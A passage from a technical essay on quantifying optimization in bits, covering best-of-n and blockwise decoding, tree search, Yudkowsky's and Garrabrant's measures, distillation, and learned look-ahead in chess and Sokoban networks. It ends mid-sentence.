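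The table uses the usual direction of the KL divergence, which averages over the new policy. AlphaZero's implicit penalty averages over the prior, which Grill and colleagues call a "reversed" divergence. It becomes infinite if the search gives zero probability to any move with nonzero probability under the prior, so the optimal policy gives every such move some probability. If the penalty used the usual direction, the optimal policy would be proportional to P·exp(Q/λ), and at 10,000 simulations Y would get 99.96% instead of 91%. As the number of simulations increases without limit, the divergence in the table levels off at 3.3 bits while the reversed one keeps growing, so a cap on one does not cap the other in the same way.

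Two programs can also get different amounts of improvement from the same number of simulations on the same position. Grill and colleagues show that if the target policy stays fixed, each move's share of visits comes within (A − 1)/(A + N) of its target probability, where A is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. With 35 moves, that is 4 percentage points at 800 simulations but 25 points at 100. Their version of AlphaZero, which computes the target policy exactly instead of relying on visit counts, outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, especially when simulations were few.

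### Building an answer in blocks

A language model's answer is also a path through a tree, with a choice of continuation at every step. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple way to search this tree, called blockwise best-of-K. The system draws K short continuations from the base policy, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the answer ends.

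Suppose the system samples K = 4 candidates for each of an answer's ten blocks. It writes 40 blocks, each a tenth of an answer long, so it generates as many tokens as ordinary best-of-4. But the tree has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, so the simple count, log₂ of the number of paths, gives 20 bits, compared with 2 for best-of-4.

The bound on the KL divergence grows tenfold as well. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the blocks before it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore a sum with one term per block, which is the chain rule for KL divergence. Every block is the winner of a small best-of-K, so Beirami and colleagues can apply their single-round bound to each term:

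$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le d\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\ \text{nats}$$

If answers vary in length, d is the average number of blocks. With K = 4, each block contributes at most 0.92 bits, so ten blocks contribute at most 9.2 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for best-of-4.

The difference can matter a great deal for rare outputs. Suppose again that the base policy produces a harmful reply once in a million answers, and that the score favours this reply at every stage. Best-of-4 raises its frequency to at most once in 250,000. Blockwise selection can multiply its probability by up to 4 at every block. If each of the reply's ten blocks has the same chance given the previous ones, about 25%, then at least one of four draws produces the right block about 69% of the time. All ten blocks come up right with probability 0.69¹⁰, or a little over 2%. Blockwise selection therefore produces the reply about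 once in 44 answers, compared with at most once in 250,000 for best-of-4 using the same number of tokens.

The bound gets looser as the blocks get shorter. With one-token blocks, the shortest possible, the bound for a 500-token answer is 459 bits. But the next token is often nearly certain, for example in the middle of a word, so at many of the 500 steps the four draws are identical and selection changes nothing.

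All this requires a score for unfinished answers. An ordinary reward model rates complete answers and may not give a useful score for the first two sentences of one. Mudgal and colleagues train a second model, a prefix scorer, to estimate the average final rating an unfinished answer would get if the base policy completed it. One of their methods takes complete answers from the base policy and trains the scorer to predict each answer's final rating from every intermediate point.

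The simple count does not depend on how good this scorer is. If the scorer returned random numbers, the count would still be 20 bits, but each winning block would be an ordinary draw from the base policy, so the divergence would be zero. Beirami and colleagues point out that their bound holds regardless of how unfinished answers are scored.

With a reasonable scorer, blockwise selection gets more out of each token. Mudgal and colleagues tested it with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and matched the rewards of best-of-K with K up to ten times smaller. If blockwise selection with K = 4 matched best-of-40, it would be worth 5.3 ordinary selection bits, about a quarter of the 20 implied by the size of the tree. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison on 1,024 prompts, using blocks of 16 tokens against whole responses of 256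 and measuring the worst-case reward across several objectives. Blockwise selection with K = 4 beat best-of-16, which generates four times as many tokens. Sixteen blocks with four options each make 32 bits by the simple count, against 4 for best-of-16. Tree size therefore correctly predicts which method does better in these tests, but the actual advantage looks far smaller than a factor of 2²⁸ in candidates.

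### Selection over many rounds

Evolutionary program search repeats the same step on finished programs. The system asks a model for K variants of a program, tests them, keeps the best one and asks for variants of that. A hundred rounds with K = 4 give 200 selection bits. Without selection, the process would generate one variant per round and keep it regardless of the test results. By the chain rule, the KL divergence from that baseline is at most 92 bits.

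That bound covers the whole history of changes. The final program's own divergence can't exceed it but can be much smaller. Suppose each new variant is unrelated to the current program, and the system keeps the best program so far. The hundred rounds then amount to a single best-of-400, or 8.6 selection bits. Bits add up over rounds only to the extent that later variants inherit what earlier rounds selected. A report of "100 rounds of 4" is therefore consistent with anything from 8.6 to 200 bits, and only inspecting the variants could narrow the range.

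Selection can also accumulate when a developer trains the model between rounds. AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the search's policy, and the improved network then supplies the prior for the next search. As a simplified example, suppose training makes a model reproduce the best-of-4 policy perfectly. Each new draw is then as good as the best of four old ones, so keeping the best of four new draws is equivalent to best-of-16 under the original policy. After ten such rounds, the result is equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, or 20 selection bits, although the system never compared more than four candidates at once. Real training is imperfect and would fall short of this. Someone who used the latest model as the base policy would measure only 2 bits in each round.

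### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* described how roughly 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours to produce OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The run would count as log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of selection if every agent had made its own attempt and a proof checker had picked the winner.

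The agents did not work independently. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the 10,000 belonged to a single group and sent one another 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. OpenAI's staff also gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group, and built new prompts from them. The group that found the proof received such prompts. If we treat that group's work as one joint attempt, there was one candidate, which gives zero bits.

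People made some of the selections too. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result as a starting point. The figure of 13.3 bits leaves out the staff's choice of problem and the contribution of the Euler result.

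It also leaves out any selection within each agent. The group wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent, which is enough to try and discard many ideas. If each of the 2.7 million messages reflected a choice between two options, the simple count would be 2.7 million bits. Anyone defending a figure between zero and 2.7 million bits would have to read the transcripts and decide which ideas were separate candidates and which of those the agents compared.

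## Can optimization power be defined without naming a search method?

Each count so far has required knowing how the system searched: how many answers it drew, how far its tree extended, or which of its agents' ideas were separate candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal uses only the result and the probability that an outcome at least as good would occur without optimization.

### The size of the target

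The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* has two inputs. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability in the absence of optimization. To score an outcome x, we add up the default probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and take minus the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

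With eight equally likely outcomes, the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The best scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A result that the default process would match or beat once in a million tries scores 19.9 bits. Scores for independent outcomes add, so coming second best in two unrelated sets of eight scores 4 bits.

A dishonest choice of ranking can make anything look optimized. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so someone who announces afterwards that this sequence was the goal could claim 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that we should treat a system as an optimizer only if stating its goal and its power shortens our description of what happens. Naming one sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so stating the invented goal doesn't shorten the description. Measures of goal-directedness try to infer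 a real goal from behaviour. Here we can take the ranking as given.

### The score of best-of-n

Suppose the base policy is the default, the proxy score supplies the ranking, and there are no ties. The first draw lands at a random point in the ranking and scores 1 nat on average. Each later draw matters only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the chance that draw number k does so is 1/k. When it does, it lands at a random point within the share of outcomes above the old winner, which adds another 1 nat on average. The expected optimization power of best-of-n is therefore

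$$H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n \ \text{nats}$$

This sum is called the nth harmonic number. For n = 16 it is 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

| Candidates, n | Selection bits | KL divergence without ties | Expected optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 bits | 3.01 bits |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 bits | 10.80 bits |

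In the first row, a system that selects nothing still scores 1.44 bits because Yudkowsky's scale puts zero at the worst possible outcome, not an ordinary one. Half of all default outcomes therefore score at least 1 bit by luck, so a score of 2 bits is very weak evidence of optimization.

We can also reverse the calculation to find the n that best explains an observed result. If the outcome's quantile under the default is u, best-of-n produces it with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is largest at n = −1/ln u. An outcome at the 99th percentile gives an equivalent n of about 99.5, and a one-in-a-million outcome gives about a million. The system might have worked the answer out directly, without drawing any candidates, and the equivalent n would then be the number of blind draws that its method replaced.

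One observation gives only a rough estimate of n. For the one-in-a-million outcome, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 25,000 to 3.7 million draws, or from 14.6 to 21.8 selection bits. A hundred independent outcomes would reduce the standard error to about 10% of n. But the default share must also be measured, and doing this by sampling takes millions of default draws for a one-in-a-million outcome and trillions for a 40-bit result. Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures can't be obtained for most real problems and offers the definition as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

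A commenter on his post objected to using the score as evidence that an optimizer exists, because the score, much like a p-value, depends on the probability of doing at least this well by default. Evidence depends instead on how likely the actual result is under each hypothesis. If we know that any optimizer present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though the default process would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Estimating the equivalent n avoids part of this problem because it compares hypotheses about n, but it requires assuming that the optimizer behaves like best-of-n for some n.

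### Default compared with what?

The number of bits can depend heavily on the default distribution. Suppose a program is meant to print small numbers and prints 0. If the default treats all ten-digit numbers as equally likely, that output has a probability of one in ten billion, which gives about 33 bits. With twenty-digit numbers, the same behaviour scores about 66 bits. One early critic of Yudkowsky's measure complained that it mostly reflects the size of the problem space, which seems right for uniform defaults like this one.

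It helps to use the real probabilities of outcomes instead of counting every outcome as equally likely. If a room left alone would be tidy on one day in 1,024, a robot that tidies it scores 10 bits, and anyone can check the figure by observing the same room without the robot. This works because the robot is easy to remove, but a taxi without its driver never moves, so it is not a useful baseline. We would have to imagine a driver who turns at random at every junction, and a different imaginary driver would give a different score.

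Yudkowsky notes that people make a similar substitution without realizing it. They give high probability to any solution they find obvious, so an AI system that reaches only obvious solutions seems to have no intelligence, even though random guessing would rarely find those solutions.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, raised a further objection. The more an observer knows about how a system works, the less its success surprises them, so the system would seem to lose optimization power as the observer learns. Another commenter replied that the measure should use the surprise of someone who assumes there is no optimizer. Learning how the robot works doesn't change how likely the outcome would be without it. This answers the objection, but two observers with different beliefs about what would happen in the room without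 the robot will still calculate different numbers of bits.

### Power and effort

The score does not account for the number of trials, time or computation used. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a critic argued that exhaustive search would therefore always score highest, since it eventually finds the best outcome. Armstrong answered that the score measures what a system achieves, so a system that has one year to run an exhaustive search that needs a thousand achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic pointed out that exhaustive search would then get different scores for ten minutes and ten years of running. Armstrong agreed that the score applies only to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm by itself.

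Another commenter compared two puzzles. In the first, the solver finds the missing number in a sum, which takes only subtraction. In the second, the solver finds true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. If each puzzle has one solution among 2²⁰ possible answers, solving either scores 20 bits, so the score doesn't reflect how much harder the second kind of puzzle can be.

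Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this argument in 2008. A reader suggested that climbing a single hill should count as less optimization than finding the highest peak among many, even if both summits are equally rare. He replied that the reader was trying to measure effort, which depends on the searcher, because a problem that is hard for one mind can be routine for another. A program could already play provably perfect checkers by then, and he argued that if easy problems required no optimization power, checkers would have stopped requiring any once someone wrote that program.

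His score therefore measures power rather than effort. Effort is closer to what computer scientists study when they count an algorithm's steps. Best-of-16 always takes 16 draws, but its power varies from batch to batch and averages 4.88 bits.

An awkward consequence of the separation is that actions requiring the same effort can score very differently. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Each takes one press, but if the default spreads its probability evenly over a million possible worlds, pressing the first scores 19.9 bits and pressing the second scores perhaps 1 bit.

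The default could instead be a person who presses one of the two buttons at random. The best world then scores 1 bit and the taco 0, which fits the small difference in difficulty much better. The commenter anticipated this fix and objected that it shifts the whole problem to the choice of default. To say that finding a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, we need a distribution that already reflects how hard tacos are to find in each place.

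### Hard to find but barely better

Armstrong himself worried that a much higher score could come with little extra value. An AI system might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw little reason to fear such a system. One reply was that the score is still correct in this case and reflects a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another 100 bits of optimization can't add much.

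That reply justifies the score as a measure of rarity, but it also means that the bits don't measure benefit or harm. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. They thought the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best.

They first tried replacing the share of default probability with a share of default utility, measured from the worst outcome. This doesn't achieve their aim, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total and so the second best of three outcomes always scores 0 bits. They rejected the idea for a different reason: the score depends on the worst outcome anyone can name, even one with zero probability.

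### Utility as code length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) gets bits from utilities by another route. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things, and an outcome to which a model assigns probability P takes −log₂ P bits. Wentworth chooses a model that treats good outcomes as probable:

$$P(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\log_2 P(x) = \log_2 Z - u(x)$$

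Here u is the utility and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length.

A building site has four possible states: a finished house with utility 2, a half-built house with utility 1, a pile of lumber with utility 0, and an empty lot with utility 0. Raising two to each utility gives 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to Z = 8, so the states' descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Turning the lumber into a finished house shortens the description by 2 bits.

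The expected description length is also the sum of the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, and their KL divergence from Wentworth's model. When the entropy is fixed, optimizing means making the world resemble the model as closely as possible. KL divergence here measures the distance left to a goal, whereas in best-of-n it measures the distance travelled from a starting point.

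MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reply that these bits are only utility in other units. A utility function has no natural scale, so multiplying every utility by ten does not change any choice between options, including gambles. On the building site, the new utilities would be 20, 10, 0 and 0, and the same house would save 20 bits instead of 2. Wentworth points out this freedom himself, and he offered the equivalence as a foundation for theories of agents, not as a way to measure optimization. The objection therefore does not refute his theorem, but it rules out using the theorem to measure how much optimization took place.

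### Six conditions that lead back to utility

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up by the same two authors, gives six formal conditions that a good measure would have to satisfy. The measure should take three inputs (a default distribution, the distribution the system actually achieves, and a utility function) and return a number.

| Condition | What it requires | Does Yudkowsky's measure meet it? |
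|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score. | No |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged. | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged. | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | A result only as good as the default on average scores 0. | No |
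| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score. | No |
| Convex-linearity | The score of a gamble between two results is the weighted average of their scores. | Yes |

A seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be "interesting and not weird" and, above all, more than a restatement of expected utility.

The six conditions together force it to do just that. By convex-linearity, the score must be an average of some number attached to each outcome. By strict monotonicity, that average must rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. A classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers which rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their scale. The numbers attached to the outcomes are therefore utilities. The condition on unchanged expected utility puts the zero at the default's average,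 which leaves

$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{\text{expected utility achieved} - \text{expected utility by default}}{\text{a scale factor}}$$

The two invariance conditions require the scale factor to grow and shrink with the utilities, and the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes meets this requirement. The theorem doesn't rule out that a cleverly chosen scale factor might be informative, and the authors call their result only moderately strong evidence against finding one.

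Some readers rejected the conditions instead. One imagined a person who wants income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score because it pays more, although the robbery is presumably harder to pull off. The authors argue that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, so the disagreement is again about whether to measure effort or results.

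### Garrabrant's measure

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping convex-linearity. His measure starts from how much a system disturbed the default distribution, but gives credit only for the disturbance that the result required. With p for the default, q for the distribution achieved and u for utility:

$$\mathrm{OP} = \min_{p'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[u]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

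The score is the smallest divergence from the default distribution to any distribution with expected utility at least as high as the achieved one. If the system lowered expected utility below the default's, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence from the achieved distribution to any distribution at least as good as the default.

Suppose that without a robot, a room would be tidy a quarter of the time and its window would be open a tenth of the time. With the robot, the room is tidy three quarters of the time and the window is open nine tenths of the time, independently of each other. The change in tidiness is a divergence of 0.79 bits and the change in the window is 2.54 bits, for a total of 3.33 bits. If the owner cares only about tidiness, a robot that never touched the window would have done equally well, so the score includes the 0.79 bits from tidiness and excludes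 the 2.54 bits from the window.

Change can also be wasted without any irrelevant window. *Optimisation Measures* uses three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 to show how Yudkowsky's measure violates strict monotonicity. Solving Garrabrant's minimization for the same outcomes gives the last column:

| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
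| The default itself | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| An even gamble between best and worst | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.02 bits |

Yudkowsky's measure gives its highest score to the gamble, which has the lowest expected utility. Garrabrant's ranks the three in the right order. It gives the certain middle outcome only 0.14 bits because a much smaller change, moving the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, also yields an expected utility of 3.

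The divergence in Garrabrant's formula averages over the default distribution, the reverse of the usual direction for best-of-n. A system that is certain to achieve the single best outcome therefore scores infinity, however likely that outcome was by default. In the usual direction, it would score minus the logarithm of the outcome's default probability, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that other notions of disturbance are possible, and this case is a good reason to consider them.

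If we measure divergence in the usual direction, we can also calculate how much of it best-of-16 wastes. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations at a divergence of 2.65 bits. Shifting the whole distribution up by the same amount takes only 1.77²/2 = 1.56 nats, or 2.25 bits. So about 0.4 bits of best-of-16's divergence are unnecessary for raising the average score.

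### Rankings or utilities

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended with doubts about the whole project. They suggested that utility may already be the right measure of optimization, so that no new one is needed, or that it may be irrelevant. They also worried that the analogy with Claude Shannon's information theory, which inspired their work, may emphasize form over substance, and that researchers should start with a concrete use for the measure. They left open how scores should add up over a sequence of events, which they considered the most promising direction.

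The researcher Alex Altair, who later suggested that utility may be irrelevant, tentatively defined optimization power in 2012 as the rate at which expected utility rises, divided by the size of expected utility. This definition is not invariant under translation. A rise from 10 to 11 counts as 10%, but if 90 is added to every utility, the same rise goes from 100 to 101 and counts as 1%.

Altair now defines optimization as a system's state moving up a ranking, and uses utility only for agents, which have to choose between uncertain prospects. For example, if states are ranked A to E from worst to best, an agent may have to choose between two gambles, one with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking doesn't determine which gamble is better, so the agent needs numbers for how good each state is. Natural selection involves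 no such choice, because mutations just occur and some of the organisms die. On this view, violating the three conditions isn't a defect in Yudkowsky's measure, because the conditions assume a utility function that optimization doesn't need.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that we need numbers again as soon as we compare systems. If one system produces the first of those prospects and another produces the second, we can't tell from the ranking which one optimizes more. We could use a default distribution to convert the states into bits and compare the averages, but we would then be using the bits as utilities.

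With five equally likely states, the first prospect averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. If the states instead had evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 4, both prospects would average 2.4. Using bits therefore builds in a preference for the riskier prospect, though nobody chose that preference. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a later text, defends the ranking approach but acknowledges that comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically also requires a probability measure or even a utility function.

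### Bringing resources back in

Yudkowsky's post ends by describing intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and efficiency depends on the resources used. The research group Dovetail measures changes of state in bits and reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time. Under this definition, a machine that gains 3 bits per puzzle doesn't become more powerful by running longer.

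Several works divide by other resources. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress toward its goal, and acknowledges that this value is defined only relative to that goal. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) surveys proposals that relate intelligence to energy.

One of these proposals doesn't need a goal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures control per joule, where control, or "empowerment", is how much a system's actions could influence what it later observes. A system whose actions change nothing has 0 bits, and one that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. The person with two buttons has 1 bit whichever button they press, which removes the puzzle about the taco. But researchers still have to decide which states count as distinguishable,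 and the paper requires them to report that choice and keep it fixed across systems. The measure also doesn't show whether the system used its control for anything.

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) keeps the goal and holds constant the set of tasks, the observer, the interface and the search budget. It then counts how many bits of extra information the system still needs to reproduce each solution. If adding a search tool cut that from 12 bits to 9, the tool's contribution would be 3 bits. Because the budget is part of the measurement, ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search count as two different systems, which settles the dispute in Armstrong's comment thread.

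## What happens to optimization already trained into the base policy?

A policy's KL divergence from itself is zero, because every likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Drawing one output and returning it applies log₂ 1 = 0 bits of selection. Both results hold however good the policy is, so a program that plays random chess moves scores zero against itself, and so does a network that beats most tournament players. Optimization power doesn't distinguish the two programs either, because a single draw averages 1.44 bits for both if each program is its own default and there are no ties.

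### Ten bits that disappear

Suppose an operator runs best-of-1024 on a model. This applies 10 bits of selection and produces a KL divergence of 8.56 bits from the base policy if there are no ties. The developer then trains the model to imitate the winning outputs. If the imitation is perfect, one draw from the new model has the same distribution as the best of 1,024 draws from the old one, but an auditor who takes the new model as the base policy now records 0 bits.

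Drawing n samples for every answer takes a lot of compute, so developers have a good reason to train a model to reproduce the results of selection. *Faster WIND* (2024) gives this as the motivation for such training, which is called best-of-N distillation. *BOND* (2024) derives the probability that best-of-n returns each output and trains a model to match those probabilities. Real training only approximates the target, so some of the 10 bits would be lost.

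If the imitation was perfect and the operator runs best-of-1024 on the new model, the selection bits from the two rounds add up to 20, as they did over repeated rounds of best-of-4, but the divergences don't add. Each round's policy diverges from the one before by 8.56 bits. These divergences sum to 17.1 bits, but the final policy diverges from the original by 18.6 bits.

Developers can also train a model for selection. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps best-of-N at inference and updates the base policy to make the winners better. Since only the winner counts, the model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones. This training improves the system without changing the number of selection bits. Testing single draws from such a model could also underestimate the quality of the whole system's output.

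The missing bits are easy to recover if someone has kept the old model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that we can measure the divergence of best-of-n from any policy, not only the one that supplied the samples. For the distilled model, we would draw outputs from it, compute their probabilities under both it and the old model, and average the log of the ratio, which gives 8.56 bits again. But the old model was also trained, so this measurement still leaves out any optimization from that earlier training.

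### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of producing a good response. A direct optimizer computes its response when it encounters a situation, for example by searching a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer has already learned a function from situations to solutions, usually from many solved examples, and only has to evaluate it.

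With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution under its objective, whereas an amortized one would reproduce the pattern of solutions in its training data as accurately as possible. Millidge concludes that a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, and that amortized systems are probably safer because their behaviour stays closer to their training data. If so, a measure that counts only run-time search still captures the more worrying kind of optimization.

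Most strong systems combine trained-in optimization with search at run time, so the two are better treated as ends of a range. AlphaZero's network proposes moves and its search revises them. Millidge thinks people work similarly, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning deliberately when a task is new and important. The best-of-1024 example can sit anywhere on the range. For instance, a developer could distill best-of-32 into the model and let the operator run best-of-32 on the result. The outputs would be the same as before, with 5 bits in the weights and 5 at run time.

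Millidge also considered whether training could produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized one. He thought this would be fairly difficult in current networks because a single pass has a fixed number of steps and no obvious way to branch. Chess is a good test case because we know what a search would look like.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search could be trained into a network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, their program runs the network once for every legal move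 and picks the move with the highest predicted value.

The network couldn't have played well just by memorizing positions. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The table gives some of the Elo ratings from a tournament between programs. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Program | Search while playing | Rating |
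|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | None | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network alone | None | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter network | One evaluation per legal move | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, which supplied the training data | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Leela's 400 simulations count as 8.6 bits and add 566 points to the rating of its policy network. But the policy networks of Leela and AlphaZero differ by 515 points, even though neither does any visible search. Counting only visible search therefore misses a difference almost as large as the gain from Leela's simulations. Search still helps a great deal, and the distilled network is 412 points weaker than the program it learned from.

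Ruoss and colleagues described their network's play as grandmaster level because it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. The network picks its move from a single evaluation of the current position and is rated 2374, slightly above the older network's 2299. It uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with the older network's 427 billion. Measuring optimization by run-time computation instead of search would therefore make the newer network look like a much weaker optimizer, even though it plays slightly better.

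### Look-ahead inside the network

"No search" in these results means no search outside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined what happens inside Leela's policy network during a single pass. They altered a puzzle position slightly so that the best move changed, ran the network on both versions, and copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original. A large change in the output means the network needed the information stored at that square.

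One important square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Copying its values reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the values of the most important other square, excluding the altered one and the first move's destination, would lower it to only about 37%. The researchers could also predict the second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

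They selected 22,500 hard puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, which can show look-ahead but not a comparison of options. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, identified the internal features that most affect each of the network's top two moves and found that the two sets overlap by only 7% on average. The network seems to process several candidate moves in parallel.

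None of this converts into bits, because no experiment has established how many candidates the network compares. Even an exact count could mislead, because a network can do the search and then not use the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favoured the winning move and the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, it played the winning move in 71.7% of them.

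*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, forms internal plans that affect its moves, although nobody had built a planner into it. The planning process resembles a search from both ends of the problem. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict a network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. They also noticed that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time for more computation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that extra computation helps, with a solve rate 4.7% higher when the network processes the first screen ten times before moving. An observer who counted only visible search would miss this planning and record just some wasted steps.

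The evidence for hidden planning in language models is weaker. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) warns that reading a future word from a model's internal values doesn't show planning, since the same test would succeed on a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion carry information that could serve as a plan at a line break, but don't use the information stored there to generate the next line.

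### Why the divergence of a reasoning model is hard to compute

A reasoning model writes out a long text before it answers. One request produces one answer, which makes 0 selection bits, although the text may try and abandon a dozen approaches. KL divergence from the model before its reasoning training looks like a better measure, because it needs no count of candidates. But it does need the probability of each answer under both models, and a model can reach the same answer by many routes. With z for the reasoning text and a for the answer:

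$$\pi(a) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\pi(a \mid z)$$

We can easily compute any single term of this sum by multiplying token probabilities, but there are too many terms to add up. If the model chooses from 100,000 tokens at each step, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. We can estimate the sum by drawing samples and counting how often each answer appears, but measuring an answer that the base policy gives once in a million attempts would take millions of samples.

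We can bound the divergence between answers from both sides. The divergence between whole transcripts, including the reasoning, is easy to estimate and gives an upper bound, because discarding the reasoning can't make two policies easier to tell apart. This bound can be very loose. If training makes a model open every reasoning text with a phrase that the base policy used one time in a thousand, the transcripts diverge by about 10 bits even if no answer changes.

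For a lower bound, we can sort answers into right and wrong. Suppose the base policy is right once in 64 attempts and the trained model is right 80% of the time. The divergence between those two rates is

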